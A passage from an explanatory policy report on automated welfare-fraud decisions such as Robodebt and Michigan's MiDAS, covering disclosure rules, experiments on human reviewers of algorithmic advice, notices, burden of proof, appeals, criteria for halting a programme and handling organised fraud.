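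Parliament has passed a narrower rule on disclosure. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations covered by the act, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026 what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what personal information those programs use. Someone reading such a policy will not learn why an agency has sent them a bill. In mid-2026, the privacy regulator was preparing guidance on transparency in automated decisions, according to LSJ, a legal journal.

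The government has also tightened its advice to officials who draft laws. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that writes federal bills, warns that automation can quickly produce many inaccurate decisions, and requires express legal authority for a system that makes decisions under legislation. That requirement might have forced an early debate about Robodebt, whose planners avoided new legislation, but a law that authorises automation can also make a bad system lawful.

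In June, Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised a bill on the national disability insurance scheme because it would allow automated decisions with few safeguards. As an example from care for older people, Chaney says that for most of a year an algorithm determined funding and staff could not override it. The government agreed to a change after pressure in the Senate, but she says it applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect".

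### What a human reviewer can catch

Most of these laws depend on a person noticing the computer's mistakes. Experiments suggest that people sometimes do, and that their success depends a lot on how the agency organises their work.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

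People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the three studies. In the second, participants followed advice more often when it matched group stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then in the news, had made them more alert to discrimination.

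These results are mildly reassuring, but they compare trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, and people may trust both too much. Participants also made a single decision in a survey, whereas a fraud reviewer may see dozens of similar cases a day.

In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly if they saw it before forming their own view. An agency could therefore give a reviewer the claim and the documents first, and reveal the software's conclusion only after the reviewer has written down their own.

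An explanation from the software may not help a human reviewer much. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested AI recommendations on 124 Dutch police officers. The officers tended to trust recommendations that agreed with their own judgment, and adding explanations did not change that.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some cases the wrong risk score. The staff did not know this, but they followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones. They had other information about each family and were free to disagree with the score.

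*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. A reviewer who can telephone an employer or read the original paper form has a real advantage over software, but one who sees only the same database fields has much less to add.

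Time limits how thoroughly reviewers can check each case. Ten reviewers who each work seven hours have a total of 4,200 minutes a day. If software sends them 1,400 cases a day, they have three minutes for each, which is enough to read the flag but not to contact anyone. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, they can handle about 93 cases a day, so the agency should send no more than that towards suspension or penalty, starting with the strongest cases.

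Reviewers must also be able to reject a fraud finding as easily as they can confirm it. They should have to give reasons for either decision, and their performance targets should not reward them for confirming fraud. In Michigan, staff had to apply the same rules as the software, so their involvement could change little.

An agency can test its reviewers by mixing in cases of people it already knows are innocent. Suppose a list has a precision of 18 percent, and the reviewers confirm every real fraud. If they clear only a quarter of the innocent people, precision rises to 23 percent. If they clear nine out of ten, it rises to 69 percent. Clearing only a quarter would show that the review is mostly a formality, even if an official signs every file.

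Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about AI tools in general, not benefit decisions, and he wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. A benefits agency short of reviewers should not make accusations it cannot check, but it could let software do the lower steps, such as drafting questions, and take fewer cases further.

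### Notice, proof and appeal

A person cannot correct an error without knowing what it is. Northern Express (2025) describes a Michigan woman named Martin who had a part-time job while she claimed unemployment benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment for each week. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS found fraud. Martin did not learn the details of the claim against her until the end of an 18-month dispute.

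A useful notice would name the records and state what the agency does not know. It might read: "Lakeside Bakery reported paying you 2,600 between January and March. You reported no earnings for the first six weeks of the year. We do not know in which weeks you earned this money. You can send us your payslips or ask us to get them." Martin could probably have answered a letter like this in a few minutes. The notice should also give the amount at stake, the deadline and a telephone number. If the agency suspects fraud, the notice should state that plainly.

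A missing reply doesn't show that the person committed fraud, or even that they received the notice. The agency should try another address or channel, and treat returned post as an undelivered notice. Under the American matching law, the 30-day period can start when the agency posts the letter, so it may end before the person has seen it. In a 2017 settlement, Michigan agreed to send fraud decisions by post as well as email (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). If there is already good evidence of a problem, continued silence may justify pausing a payment, but it doesn't justify imposing a debt or accusing the person of fraud.

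The burden of proof should depend on who is asking for money. An agency can reasonably require people applying for a benefit to show that they qualify, since they know their own circumstances. When an agency wants money back years later, it should have to prove the debt, because it chose when to check, it can often demand records from employers and banks, and the person may have thrown away their payslips. If it alleges fraud, it should also have to prove intent with evidence beyond the discrepancy itself.

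Agencies should wait until an appeal is over before collecting a debt. Michigan promised this in the 2017 settlement, and the Royal Commission recommended that Australian staff not begin or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows them to. Waiting usually costs the government little, because it can still collect a valid debt later, but a person who loses wages to a false debt may also lose a home before the appeal is over.

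The person who hears the appeal should be independent of the agency and able to consider new evidence. Decisions also need to be public, with names removed. During Robodebt, the tribunal did not publish important first-level decisions on benefits, and the Royal Commission later recommended publishing them.

### When to halt a programme

A data error may affect thousands of cases, but appeals correct them one at a time. Before an agency has savings targets and a public position to defend, it should therefore decide what would make it stop the audit.

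One possible trigger for halting new penalties is the share of appeals the agency loses. Suppose it expects to lose 10 percent. Losing 3 of the first 10 could easily be bad luck, since it would lose at least that many about 7 percent of the time. Losing 15 of the first 50 is the same rate, but the chance of losing that many is less than one in 10,000. A rule might halt new penalties once at least 50 people have appealed and the agency has lost at least 30 percent of the cases.

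Appeals alone are a poor way to detect problems, because many people never appeal and those who do may have unusually good cases. The agency should also re-examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions and apply a limit to the errors found there as well. Repeated rulings that the method itself is unlawful should stop the programme even if neither limit is exceeded. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's benefits agency set up a system to identify appeal decisions that raise such legal problems and bring them to senior officials.

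The agency can keep searching for fraud, by running queries and asking questions, while it suspends new penalties and the collection of old ones. It then has to find everyone affected by the same fault, including people who have already paid.

The agency should repay the people it wrongly charged without waiting for them to apply, since its own accounts show whom it charged and how much it collected. The refund should include penalties and interest, and the agency should correct any fraud record it passed to others. Compensation for a lost home or an illness is harder, because someone has to establish what the false debt caused. Combining refunds and compensation can send money to people who were not harmed. The Dutch government made large fixed payments that apparently went to many parents it had not wronged.

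### Organised fraud and the case for speed

Critics can argue that such safeguards were designed for honest people who make mistakes. A criminal group that has stolen a thousand identities will not answer letters, and it may move the money abroad before the 30 days are up. A detailed notice could also teach criminals how to avoid detection. The Dutch government used a similar argument to keep SyRI's risk model secret.

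These are good reasons to hold suspicious *new* payments before they go out. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 new claims a week, worth 600 each, and holds 1 percent of them. If one in five of the held claims is fraudulent, the agency stops 12,000 a week in fraudulent payments and makes 80 honest people wait. That trade-off is reasonable if the wait is a few days.

The hold needs a fixed limit, such as five working days, after which the agency pays unless an official has found specific evidence against the claim. Without the limit, a staff shortage would turn a short hold into a suspension, and the 80 honest people would go unpaid. The agency should also telephone or meet claimants during the hold, using contact details recorded before the suspicious claim. A real person whose identity has been stolen can often clear this up quickly.

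An agency can limit what criminals learn about its methods by telling people which record it relied on without revealing the query that picked them out. Someone who learns that a wage report contradicts their claim can then correct the report without learning what other patterns the agency looks for.

If a 45-minute review costs an agency 45, reviewing a debt of 30 loses money, and the agency would do better to drop such debts than to collect them unchecked. For larger debts, the review costs little compared with the money at stake or with the refunds and lawsuits that follow a mistake.

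Michigan's law already treats suspected identity fraud separately by exempting it from some time limits on recovery. Alleged debts that are years old do not need to be pursued quickly. Robodebt pursued people over earnings from as long ago as 2010, and allowing another month to obtain their payslips would not have let anyone escape.
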